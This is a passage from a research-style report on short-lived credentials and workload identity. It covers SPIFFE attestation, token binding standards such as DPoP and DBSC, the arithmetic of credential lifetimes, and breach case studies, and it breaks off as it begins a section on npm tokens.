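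SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, which is an identity given to a running program based on evidence about where and how it runs. Gathering and checking that evidence is called attestation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the two stages of attestation in SPIRE, the software that implements the standard.

SPIRE first identifies the machine. A small program on each machine, called an agent, has to show the central SPIRE server which machine it is on. On AWS, the agent gets an identity document from the cloud provider and passes it to the server, which checks it with AWS. On a company's own hardware, the evidence can come from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip whose private keys can't leave it. The server encrypts a challenge that only one particular chip can decrypt, so a correct answer shows that the chip is present. After identifying the machine, the server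 gives the agent a certificate and a list of the programs that may run there.

The second stage identifies the program. A payments program, for example, connects to the agent on the same machine and requests an identity without presenting a password or key. The agent queries the operating system to find which process opened the connection, then looks up details such as the process's user account and the location of its executable file. If these match an entry on the list, the agent gives the program a short-lived certificate with a name such as "spiffe://prod.example.com/payments/api". SPIRE automatically replaces the certificate before it expires.

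The company still has to record in advance which chips are in its machines and which user account runs the payments program. SPIFFE notes that these records are not secrets in the usual sense. But they must be correct, because an intruder who can add an entry can get a payments certificate without stealing anything. A company that uses attestation should therefore control changes to the records as carefully as it used to protect the password, for instance by requiring a second person's approval.

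The agent must also verify that it is connected to the real SPIRE server. Administrators usually arrange this by copying a file with the server's public certificates to each machine, but an intruder who replaces the file can impersonate the server. SPIFFE proposes that servers prove their identity with TPMs too. Its design also uses two independent servers, so that if one fails, the other can continue to issue certificates. The program that joins the two is new, and its documentation describes it as not yet ready for production, although SPIFFE says some sites already use it in production.

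SPIFFE also points out that a TPM identifies the machine making a request but does not show whether that machine has been compromised. An intruder who controls the operating system can give the agent false answers, and could probably obtain the identity of every program registered for that machine. The intruder should not be able to obtain identities registered only for other machines, because the server sends each agent only the entries for its own machine.

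### Credential brokers

A workload identity establishes which program is making a request, but not what that program may do. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (Avirneni, 2025) therefore recommends adding a credential broker, comparing SPIFFE to a passport authority and the broker to border control. The broker checks the program's identity, consults the company's policy and issues a short-lived credential for the requested task. AWS's token service can issue the credential after separate policy software approves the request.

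Many companies skip the decision and tie each identity permanently to a role. Avirneni lists this as a mistake because it grants access automatically, whatever the circumstances. A build job with a fixed role has a standing privilege even if all its credentials expire within minutes, because it can always get new ones.

Avirneni's sample policy shows how easily a broker can reproduce the problem. It lets one deployment job write to one store of finished software and refuses every other request. That access is narrow, but the job can write at any hour, even if no one has approved a release. Avirneni notes that a company could add conditions on time or human approval, which would make the access just-in-time.

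A company can run one central broker or place a small one beside each job. A central broker gives the company a single log and a consistent policy, but its failure could leave every job without credentials, and an intruder who took it over could issue credentials for anything it serves. Small brokers contain the damage better but take more work to maintain. Avirneni considers the added delay negligible for most jobs, though not for programs that need new credentials every second, but gives no measurements.

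### Why a copied token works elsewhere

Many of the tokens these services issue are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. The receiving server checks the signature, expiry time and permitted actions, and a copied token passes all three checks, so a thief can use it from any computer until it expires. The temporary AWS keys have a similar weakness. Seeing a signed request doesn't reveal the secret key, but a thief who copies the key and session token from the user's computer can sign new requests from anywhere.

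Tokens can leak through software flaws such as Heartbleed, a bug that let outsiders read parts of a web server's memory, according to Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. They also describe a dishonest or compromised service that receives a user's token and presents it to other services. Naming one permitted recipient in each token would prevent this, but they say many organisations have found that too cumbersome.

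Web browsers use bearer tokens too, in the form of session cookies, which keep a user logged in to a website. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes malware, such as LummaC2, that collects cookies from infected computers. The thieves can then enter the accounts without a password, and they often sell the access. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that software alone can't reliably prevent cookies from being copied on any operating system.

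### Binding a token to a key

Proof of possession requires whoever presents a token to also prove that they hold a particular private key, so a copied token is not enough on its own. SSH certificates already work this way. Two internet standards add it to OAuth, a widely used system for giving programs access tokens.

The older standard, *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, 2020), uses certificates. Normally, when a program connects to a website, only the website presents a certificate. Under this standard, the program also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service that issues the token includes in it a hash of the program's certificate, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate changes. When the program uses the token, the receiving server hashes the certificate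 on that connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. Someone who steals the token but not the private key can't open a connection with the right certificate, so the server rejects the token.

The program can create and sign its own certificate, because the server only needs to check that the program is using the same key as when it received the token. However, the program and the server must both support certificates on the connection, and Fett and colleagues say that web browsers handle them too awkwardly for many applications.

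The DPoP standard requires a program to prove, in each request, that it holds the private key tied to its token. The program creates a key pair and, when it asks for a token, proves that it holds the private key. The issuer then puts a hash of the public key in the token. Each time the program uses the token, it attaches a newly signed proof that covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The server checks that the key matches the token and that the other details match the request. It accepts a proof only for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes, and can store the unique numbers to detect a reused proof.

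The program sets the timestamp, so it can date proofs in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares such proofs on a work computer and takes them to another machine, out of reach of the bank's controls. The server can prevent this by sending an unpredictable value that the next proof must include. Without that value, prepared proofs can work for as long as the token does, so Fett and colleagues advise against long-lived tokens in that case.

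Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) protect browser cookies. When a user signs in to a participating website, the browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and registers the public key with the site. The site issues short-lived cookies and renews them only if the browser proves that it still has the private key. The cookies remain bearer tokens, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires but can't renew it on another computer. A website can keep most of its existing software and add one service to register keys and another to renew cookies.

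In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues announced that DBSC was available in Chrome 146 on Windows, with macOS to follow, although Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, gives the version as 145. By late May it was on by default for users of Google's business services, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support themselves. Ackerman and colleagues report a significant drop in session theft during an earlier rollout but give no figure. The two OAuth standards are finished and any developer can use them, but neither includes adoption figures, so it is unclear how many tokens are still plain bearer tokens.

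### An intruder on the device

None of these methods stops an intruder who controls the device from using the key there. A security chip prevents a malicious program from copying the private key, but the program can still use the chip to sign data, just as the browser does. Fett and colleagues add that while the victim's computer is online, the program can produce fresh proofs there and send them, along with the token, to another machine that makes the requests. The program may also be able to start a new login in the background and bind the resulting token to the intruder's own key, so that the token would still work after the victim's computer went offline.

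Binding prevents a thief from copying a key once and using it months later. If the stolen key in the opening example had been in the laptop's security chip, the thief would have had to use it, or set up another way in, during the week before the IT department wiped the laptop.

A company can further limit a malicious program's chance to use the key by keeping the key on a separate device that someone has to touch. Miller's certificate format supports such keys, and by default the server refuses a signature if nobody touched the device. An option also requires the device to verify the user, for example with a PIN. A malicious program then can't use the key while the administrator is away, though it can still wait for the administrator to log in.

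## How short does a lifetime have to be?

The credentials described so far last from five minutes (GitHub's token) to a working day (the administrator's certificate). Companies can choose many of these lifetimes. Simple arithmetic shows how much a shorter lifetime protects them, and against which intruders.

### The time left on a stolen credential

If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, it has on average half that lifetime left. The thief would have an average of 45 days to use a 90-day key and 30 minutes to use a one-hour key.

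The thief also needs some time, *a*, to do anything useful with the credential, such as copying a set of files. A theft with less than *a* left before the credential expires comes too late, so the share of thefts that succeed is 1 − *a*/L, or zero if L is shorter than *a*. Moving from 90 days to one hour cuts the average time left by a factor of more than 2,000, but a thief who needs five minutes can still use 55/60, or 92%, of the one-hour credentials they steal.

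These formulas assume that the thief steals at a random moment and can't renew the credential. A malicious program that waits for the administrator to log in breaks the first assumption, because it gets a fresh credential with nearly all of L left. If it can also request renewals, L hardly matters. The formulas overestimate how long a thief can use old credentials found in a backup or a log. If a program writes each of its hourly keys to a log for a year, the log contains 8,760 keys and only the last one still works.

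### Privilege-hours and patient intruders

Rights can be measured in a similar way, by counting one privilege-hour for each hour in which one account has privileged rights. Fifty engineers with permanent rights hold 50 × 8,760 = 438,000 privilege-hours a year. If each engineer instead receives two grants a week, each lasting two hours, the total is 50 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 10,400, or 2.4% of the original. An attacker who breaks into a random engineer's account and has to act immediately will find privileged rights there about one time in 40.

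An intruder who can wait is far more likely to encounter a grant. If an engineer's grants arrive independently and at random, at an average of two a week, someone who controls the engineer's machine for 14 days can expect four. The probability of encountering at least one is 1 − e^(−4), or about 98%. On the same assumptions, and counting any grant already open when the intruder arrives, the probability is 3.5% for a stay of an hour, 27% for a day and 87% for a week.

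Real grants aren't randomly timed. If the engineer needs exactly two grants every week, an intruder who stays 14 days is certain to be there for one. If the engineer has rights only during an on-call week that comes every seven weeks, as it might in the 14-person rotation described earlier, the chance falls to 43%.

Shortening each grant barely helps against this intruder, who can prepare the commands in advance and needs only one opportunity. Cutting the grants from two hours to one halves the privilege-hours but leaves the 98% unchanged. Halving the number of grants reduces it only to 86%. To reach 14%, the company would have to limit each engineer to one grant every 13 weeks, which would mean automating nearly all the work. It could also restrict what the intruder can do with a grant, for instance by having a colleague approve each command.

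### How quickly intruders work and how long they stay

Security companies publish figures that help estimate *a* and how long intruders stay. CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the time from an intruder's first access to lateral movement to another system. It reports that breakout time for criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the thieves began copying data out within four minutes.

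Some attackers don't need to move between machines. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that phones employees, tricks them into giving up their company logins and takes data directly from online services. In one case, the group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

The table applies the formula to three attackers. One needs five minutes, one needs the average breakout time, and one buys the credential a week after the theft.

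| Lifetime | Average time left | Usable thefts if *a* is 5 minutes | If *a* is 29 minutes | If *a* is 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% | None | None |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 92% | 52% | None |
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 99% | 94% | None |
| 90 days | 45 days | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 92% |

A certificate that expires after a working day is therefore useless to anyone who buys it a week later, but it stops almost nobody who uses it as soon as they steal it. Stopping the fastest thieves by expiry alone would require lifetimes of a few minutes or less. Breakout time only roughly approximates *a*, since an intruder may spend most of it finding a credential to steal.

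Criminals also pass on access sooner than they used to. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between a first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the initial infection. An expiring credential does little against this kind of handover, because the second group receives a working foothold on the machine.

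Dwell time, the period an intruder spends inside an organisation before someone notices, is much longer. Mandiant put the median for 2025 at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days, and intruders using a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who stay on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which often lack monitoring software. An espionage group that spent 122 days on one engineer's machine would be there for about 35 grants if the engineer received two a week. Even with one grant every 13 weeks, the group would have a 74% chance of being there for at least one.

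Both companies draw on the incidents they handle, so their figures may not be typical. Mandiant's dwell times also cover an intruder's whole stay in an organisation, and the intruder may spend only part of it on a useful machine. But the figures leave out intruders nobody has found, so the true median could well be longer.

### What happens to leaked cloud keys

Researchers have deliberately published keys to measure how soon somebody uses a leaked credential. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes an experiment with 75 working AWS keys, each in its own GitHub repository. Each repository was public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The first use of a key came after six minutes. The experimenter, posting on a forum as peternovakdev, added that most first contacts came at around eight minutes and that the busiest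 visitor only checked whose keys they were. The experiment therefore measured how soon somebody finds a key, which may be well before anyone does damage with it.

An older experiment, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, found an even shorter time. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that anyone can follow new public GitHub repositories in real time. This makes GitHub an unusually dangerous place to leak a key. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, where security specialists report attacks, also posted keys in several places. Visitors tested the ones on GitHub within minutes but left others alone for days. Almost all the attempts on the GitHub keys came from one company, so some of this traffic probably comes from security researchers.

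If a scanner takes eight minutes to find a key published at a random point in its one-hour lifetime, there is an 87% chance that the key still works. But many leaked keys stay public far longer. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) used nine snapshots of the web to trace working credentials that website owners had accidentally exposed in their pages. The credentials stayed public for an average of 12 months and a maximum of 60, and the number still exposed fell by only 10% in the first month. Cloud credentials were exposed for less time, possibly because developers or automated systems had cancelled the keys. A key with a one-day lifetime would have been useless after the first day of a year-long exposure, even if the owner never noticed the leak.

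### A game of repeated theft

An intruder who loses access when a credential expires can try to steal the next one. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a key or a machine. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and each move has a cost. The defender's move might be to change the password, and the attacker's to steal it again. Neither player sees the other's moves as they happen.

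Each player's payoff is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving:

benefit = γ − kα

Here γ is the fraction of time the player controls the resource, k is the cost of one move, measured in units of time in control, and α is the number of moves per unit of time. If the defender changes a key every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 20 days, with neither knowing the other's timing, the attacker steals the key in half of the 10-day intervals. The attacker holds it for half of each of those intervals on average, which is a quarter of the time overall.

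Van Dijk and colleagues prove that a defender who moves at fixed intervals from a random starting point does better than one who moves at randomly varying intervals with the same average rate, provided the attacker gets no information during the game. This is because a theft is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. Suppose a company alternates between changing its key after 2 days and after 18, for an average of 10. Nine in ten thefts happen during an 18-day interval, and the thief keeps the key for 8.2 days on average. If the company changed the key exactly every 10 days, the thief would keep it for 5 days on average.

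The result reverses if the attacker can find out when the defender last moved. A thief with a stolen password can do this by trying to log in from time to time. If the password changes at fixed intervals, the thief soon learns the schedule, steals each new password just after the change and controls the account nearly all the time. The defender's best-known answer is to make the intervals random. If they follow an exponential distribution, knowing when the last change happened doesn't help the thief predict the next one. In simulations, adding a fixed wait before each random interval raised the defender's benefit by 15% to 140%, because both players moved less often. Nobody has shown which random schedule is best.

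Random timing is less useful for certificates than for passwords, because a certificate works until its stated expiry time even if its owner has already fetched a new one.

The game's most useful result for choosing a lifetime is that a defender who moves often enough can make the attack not worth repeating. An attacker without information gives up if the interval between changes is shorter than 2k, where k is the effort of one theft, measured in time of control. One who knows the schedule gives up if the interval is shorter than k. If each theft takes effort worth 10 days of control, changing the key more often than every 20 days deters the first attacker, and more often than every 10 days deters the second. Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that defenders should make their own moves easy enough to repeat often.

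This works only if each theft takes the attacker some effort. An intruder who already controls a laptop can read every new key stored in an ordinary file with almost no effort, so no practical lifetime is short enough. Proof of possession with a key in a security chip makes each theft harder. The payoff also depends on the attacker valuing time in control. Van Dijk and colleagues distinguish this from "a one-time mission", and a thief who wants a single copy of some files may need only a few minutes.

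Researchers have since changed the rules to make the game more realistic. *FlipThem*, which extends it to several resources, lists versions in which players can test who is in control before they move, and versions in which the attacker's moves take time and the defender's moves are visible.

### Why forced password changes disappointed

*FlipIt* assumes that a stolen credential is useless once it has been changed. For decades, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months for the same reason. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested this assumption at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months.

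The university gave the researchers 51,141 scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, each with 4 to 15 successive passwords. They recovered 31,075 of the passwords, which gave them usable histories for 7,752 accounts. They wrote a program that starts from an old password and tries small changes, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2". It first tries the changes that are most common in other accounts.

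Zhang and colleagues' program found a later password from an earlier one in 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. That rate applies to a thief who can make unlimited guesses, for example against a stolen encrypted file. Login pages often lock an account after a few wrong attempts, but the program still broke 13% of accounts within five guesses and 18% within ten. Among users who had already made this kind of small change once, it found a later password in up to 63% of accounts.

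The sample leans towards weak passwords, because it includes only accounts for which the researchers had recovered at least one password. But even if the program had failed on every account they left out, it would have succeeded on about 31% of all accounts. For those users, the three-month lifetime gave almost no protection against a thief who already had an old password.

Short-lived certificates and tokens avoid this problem because software generates each new key at random, so knowing the old key doesn't help an attacker guess the next. Users also don't have to invent and remember a replacement, the work that led people to change one digit. The study is therefore strong evidence against making people renew secrets by hand, but little evidence against automatic renewal.

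### Expiry and revocation

In principle, a company can give credentials long lifetimes and still cancel them quickly by revoking them. Websites have tried this for years, and their experience has led the industry to shorten lifetimes instead.

A website uses a certificate to prove to browsers that it controls its domain name. Someone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site to any user whose traffic they can divert. Issuers have long had to revoke a certificate within 24 hours in some cases, but news of the revocation also has to reach browsers, which can query the issuer each time or download lists of revoked certificates.

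The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on their rules, explains in *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) why revocation has worked badly. A page may load content from dozens of domains, and checking whether each certificate has been revoked slows the page down or fails when a query times out. Issuers also don't always revoke certificates on time, even when the rules clearly require it. Browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably, and need only a clock to do so.

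The ballot also cites research on stale certificates, whose contents were correct when issued but no longer are. For example, if a domain changes hands, its former owner may still hold a valid certificate and its key. Because nothing was stolen, nobody may think to revoke the certificate. A shorter lifetime limits how long the former owner could impersonate the site, even if nobody notices.

The Forum approved the change with 29 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the maximum certificate lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 on March 15, 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By the L/2 rule, the average time left on a stolen key will drop from 199 days to 23.5.

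Website owners can already choose much shorter lifetimes. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, made 160-hour certificates available to everyone. Under the Forum's rules, these can omit revocation information, as webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026) explains. Expiry then replaces revocation completely, and a stolen key works for 80 hours on average. However, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, says that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days.

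Microsoft chose faster revocation over shorter token lifetimes for employee logins in Entra. An ordinary Entra access token lasts about an hour, and an employee whose account the company has just disabled can often keep using one until it expires. Microsoft says it tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk. It instead built Continuous Access Evaluation, in which Entra notifies participating services when, for example, an administrator disables an account or a user changes a password. The services then reject the token, usually almost immediately but sometimes after up to 15 minutes. Because these services no longer rely on expiry alone, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours.

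This works well when an employee is dismissed, because the company knows exactly when to act, but less well when a token is stolen and nobody notices. If no event triggers a cancellation, a thief can use a stolen 28-hour token for 14 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. If cancellation takes 15 minutes to take effect, a 28-hour token with revocation gives the thief less time on average than a one-hour token only if the company detects the theft within about 15 minutes. Few companies can count on that, since the median dwell time is 14 days.

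Even an organization that knows about a leak may take days to cancel the credentials. In May 2026, a researcher found cloud keys and other secrets belonging to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in a contractor's public GitHub repository. VPNCentral's *CISA contractor-linked GitHub leak exposed AWS GovCloud credentials and internal secrets* cites the journalist Brian Krebs's finding that the keys still worked about 48 hours after the repository went offline. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the agency was still struggling to invalidate leaked credentials days after the discovery. Staff may hesitate to cancel a key if they don't know which programs depend on it. Software that replaces keys every hour removes that worry, because every program that uses them must already be able to switch to a new one.

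An intruder who can renew credentials can keep access however short their lifetime is, so a company still needs to be able to revoke the compromised account's right to new ones. Once it does, the intruder can use the credentials already issued only until they expire, which is soon if lifetimes are short.

### The cost of renewing more often

Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. A website needs about 8 certificates a year at 47 days each and 55 at 160 hours, while a program with one-hour keys needs 8,760. People can't do this by hand. Let's Encrypt originally chose 90 days because it was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for site owners to manage without it. It will move to 45 days, and its guidance, *From 90 to 45*, warns users to check that their software will renew on time, since a schedule that suited 90-day certificates may be too slow.

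Shorter lifetimes also leave less time to repair a broken issuer. If software renews each credential halfway through its life, a credential that was about to be renewed when the issuer failed has only half its lifetime left. That is 80 hours for a 160-hour certificate, but 30 minutes for a one-hour key. Short lifetimes require more accurate clocks too, because a server whose clock runs more than five minutes fast will reject a five-minute token as soon as it arrives.

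The company in the earlier example could replace its administrator's eight-hour certificate with a one-hour one. That would cut the average time left after a theft from four hours to 30 minutes. An intruder who needs 29 minutes would then have enough time after 52% of thefts, down from 94%. But if the certificate authority failed, the administrator could be sure of only 30 minutes of further work instead of four hours. If the authority runs on the same servers that the administrator has to repair, it may be safer to keep the eight-hour certificate and put a shorter limit on the administrator's rights.

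## Have short-lived credentials reduced credential theft?

There appears to be no controlled study of this question, nor any study comparing thefts at an organisation before and after it shortened its credentials' lifetimes. The evidence consists of surveys of leaked secrets and old keys, accounts of individual break-ins, and what happened after a rule change at npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software.

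Short lifetimes could help in three ways. Thieves might steal fewer credentials because fewer working ones sit in files, stolen credentials might expire before anyone tries them, and a thief already using one might lose access sooner. There is fairly good evidence that expiry makes old stolen credentials useless, but little evidence that it reduces the number of thefts. In the best-known break-ins, thieves who were already using stolen credentials lost access because somebody noticed them, not because a credential expired.

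Accounts of break-ins probably make expiry look less effective than it is, because companies don't publish reports when a thief tries an expired credential and fails. A company could measure some of these failures by counting attempts to use expired credentials from unfamiliar computers, although ordinary programs also send them by mistake. Surveys can mislead too, because companies that use short-lived credentials may also have larger security teams and better monitoring. A lower rate of theft among them wouldn't prove that the short lifetimes were responsible.

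### Leaked secrets that still work

Programmers often write passwords and keys directly into their code and publish them by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming numbers, and it added 105 detectors to its search during the year. Programmers also made 43% more commits (saved changes) to public code. Leaks per commit therefore fell by about 6%, and most of the increase in leaks reflects the growth in published code.

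In January 2025, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found and confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked, and 64% did a year later. For secrets leaked in later years, GitGuardian estimates that 66% from 2023, 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025 still work. Owners who don't cancel a leaked secret within the first year seem rarely to do so later. GitGuardian emails people as soon as it finds a secret in their public code, so many of these owners probably received a warning. GitGuardian thinks they don't cancel the secret because they fear breaking the programs that use it.

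These figures show how long a thief can use a permanent secret, but not whether companies with temporary credentials suffer fewer thefts. A one-hour token leaked in 2022 would have expired long ago and would no longer be counted.

### The age of cloud keys

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) tracks the age of the permanent keys that companies still use. Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security software, and its sample is thousands of its own customers. Among AWS user accounts with an active key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Among the accounts that programs use in Google Cloud, the share rose from about 17% to 29%. Microsoft's figure fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13% in 2026.

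The switch to temporary credentials could itself explain part of the increase. Datadog leaves out accounts that have no permanent key, so a company that moves its newer programs to temporary credentials removes young keys from the sample and leaves the old ones. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 accounts with permanent keys have keys more than three years old. If the company moves 40 of the newer accounts to temporary credentials, the share with old keys rises from 20% to 33% (20 of 60), even though the company is safer.

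But companies are still creating permanent keys. In 2026, 43% of the AWS accounts had a key created in the past year, though some of these may have replaced older keys. This has hardly changed since Datadog (2025) found that 59% of the accounts had a key more than a year old.

New AI products are adding to the number of long-lived credentials. Microsoft's cloud AI service creates permanent keys by default, and Datadog found that 97% of the organisations using it kept that default. GitGuardian counted 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, an increase of 81%.

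Datadog also measured which kind of cloud credentials organisations give their GitHub build jobs.

| Cloud provider | Temporary credentials only | Both kinds | Permanent keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Microsoft Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

The AWS figure in the first column was 37% in 2024, so adoption on AWS is growing quickly. An organisation in the middle column has made much of the switch, but a thief can still look for its permanent keys.

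### The share of breaches that begin with stolen credentials

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes an annual study of data breaches. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen credentials. The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year, according to GitGuardian.

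This fall does not show that short-lived credentials reduced theft. Security Point Break (2026) points out that Verizon moved pretexting, in which an attacker tricks somebody with an invented story, into its own category. A share can also fall while the number of thefts stays the same. If 220 of 1,000 breaches begin with stolen credentials and software flaws then cause 700 more breaches, the share drops from 22% to 13%.

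Intruders also use stolen credentials after the first break-in. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* cites Verizon's finding that credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches. If that figure includes the 13% of breaches that began with credential abuse, then in two thirds of the breaches involving credential abuse, the intruder got in another way and used a credential later.

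Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, among ransomware victims who had previously leaked a credential, half had done so within 95 days before the attack. The attackers may not have used those particular credentials. If they did, many of them waited for months, and a credential that lasted a day would have expired before they used it.

### Leaked keys whose certificates expired

Website certificates give more direct evidence about expiry, because they all have an end date and their owners sometimes leak the private keys. *Private Key Leaks in the Wild* (Ferry, Valadon and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at GitGuardian and Google, compared 945,560 private keys leaked since 2021 with public logs of website certificates. It found that 42,690 of the keys belonged to at least one certificate.

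GitGuardian says that about half of those keys, roughly 21,000, had a valid certificate when they leaked. By September 2025, only 2,622 did, about 12% as many. Of the permanent secrets that GitGuardian tracks, between 64% and 77% still worked, depending on the year they leaked. The two groups contain different kinds of secrets with different owners, so the lifetimes may not explain the whole gap. But this very large gap is the best available evidence that expiry makes leaked credentials useless.

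Revocation seems to have contributed little. Ferry and colleagues found only 80 revoked certificates when they checked in September, and the issuers had cited a compromised key for just three. The researchers then sent the owners more than 4,300 warning emails and received 54 replies. They had more success asking the issuers to revoke 2,193 certificates.

By January 2026, 58% of the 2,622 certificates had expired and issuers had revoked another 18.5%. The tool that produced these figures checks the expiry date first, so it may have counted some revoked certificates as expired. Even so, expiry appears to have invalidated more certificates in four months than a determined campaign by two security teams did.

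A short certificate lifetime protects against a leaked key only if each renewal creates a new key, and some owners renewed with the same one. Among the keys leaked on GitHub that still had a valid certificate, about 20% had one that would expire at least two years after the leak. Website certificates could last no more than 398 days, so the owners must have obtained these certificates after the leak, using a key that was already public. One key appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years.

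### Slow thieves and fast ones

Five well-known break-ins show that how much a short lifetime helps depends heavily on when the thief uses the credential. The details come mainly from the companies' own accounts and from Google's security staff, including Mandiant, who investigated some of the thefts.

| Incident | Credential | Lifetime | Period of abuse | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Temporary AWS keys for a server's role | Hours, with automatic replacement | Two days in March | The company fixed the server's settings in July, after an outsider's tip |
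| CircleCI, 2022–23 | An employee's login session, then new access tokens | Limited, but renewable through the employee's account | At least December 19 to 22 | The company cut off the employee's account on January 4, after a customer reported suspicious activity |
| Cloudflare, 2023 | One service token and the credentials of three service accounts | Until somebody replaced them | November 14 to 24 | Security staff noticed the intruder and cut off access |
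| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Passwords | Up to several years | Weeks, starting in April | Customers changed passwords and required a second login factor |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Tokens giving a supplier access to customers' data | Renewable until revoked | August 8 to 18 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens |

Expiry would have helped most in the thefts from customers of Snowflake, a company that hosts databases. Malware had collected the passwords from people's computers, in some cases as early as November 2020, and the thieves logged in with them in 2024. Mandiant notified approximately 165 organisations that they might be affected. Making staff change their passwords every three months would have been a weak remedy, because Zhang and colleagues could often guess the next password from the last. A second login factor would have stopped a thief who had only the password, however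 old it was.

In October 2023, an intruder at Okta, the login provider for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare replaced almost all of them but missed four because it believed nobody was using them. The intruder first tried these 27 days after the theft, then read internal documents and some source code. Credentials that lasted a day would have expired nearly four weeks earlier, even if Cloudflare had overlooked them.

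Thieves who broke into Capital One, a US bank, and CircleCI, which runs build jobs for software companies, used temporary credentials before they expired. The Capital One intruder exploited a badly configured server to get the temporary keys for the server's role, then used them to copy data about roughly 106 million people. AWS replaces such keys automatically, so an intruder who could still reach the server could have fetched new ones. The role could read the data at any time, so it was a standing privilege even though its keys were short-lived. Capital One learned of the theft four months later, long after the stolen keys had expired.

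At CircleCI, malware on an engineer's laptop stole a session cookie, which let the thief into the engineer's account without the second login factor. The account could create access tokens for production systems, and the thief used the short-lived session to copy a large number of customers' secrets, many of them permanent. CircleCI had to ask all its customers to replace the secrets they had stored there.

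Companies can make stolen temporary keys harder to use by accepting them only from their own accounts or networks. Datadog found that 55% of organisations on AWS had at least one such rule in 2026, up from 40% in 2025, though most applied it separately to individual file stores. Datadog also reports that recent malware searches cloud servers for temporary keys as well as permanent ones, which suggests that attackers expect to use the temporary keys before they expire.

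In the Salesloft case, thieves stole credentials held by the victims' supplier. Drift, a chat product owned by Salesloft, had permission to read its customers' records in Salesforce, a service for managing sales and support. The thieves took the tokens that carried this permission and exported data from more than 700 organisations. OAuth, the system behind these tokens, commonly pairs a short-lived access token with a longer-lived refresh token that can obtain new access tokens, so having the access token expire offers little protection on its own. A customer could have required just-in-time access for all its own staff and still lost data through the supplier.

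It is less clear that a shorter limit on the whole arrangement would have helped, because the thieves had reached the supplier's own systems and might have taken the replacement tokens too. Proof of possession might have helped more, if the supplier kept its private keys where the thieves couldn't copy them. The thieves searched the exported records for passwords and cloud keys that customers had pasted into support requests, and a short-lived credential would probably have expired before they found it.

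### What happened when npm shortened its tokens

npm comes closest to a natural experiment, because GitHub, which owns it, changed the rules for all publishers at about the same time. Anyone who holds a package's publishing token can release a new version to its users. Until late 2025, such a token could last indefinitely.

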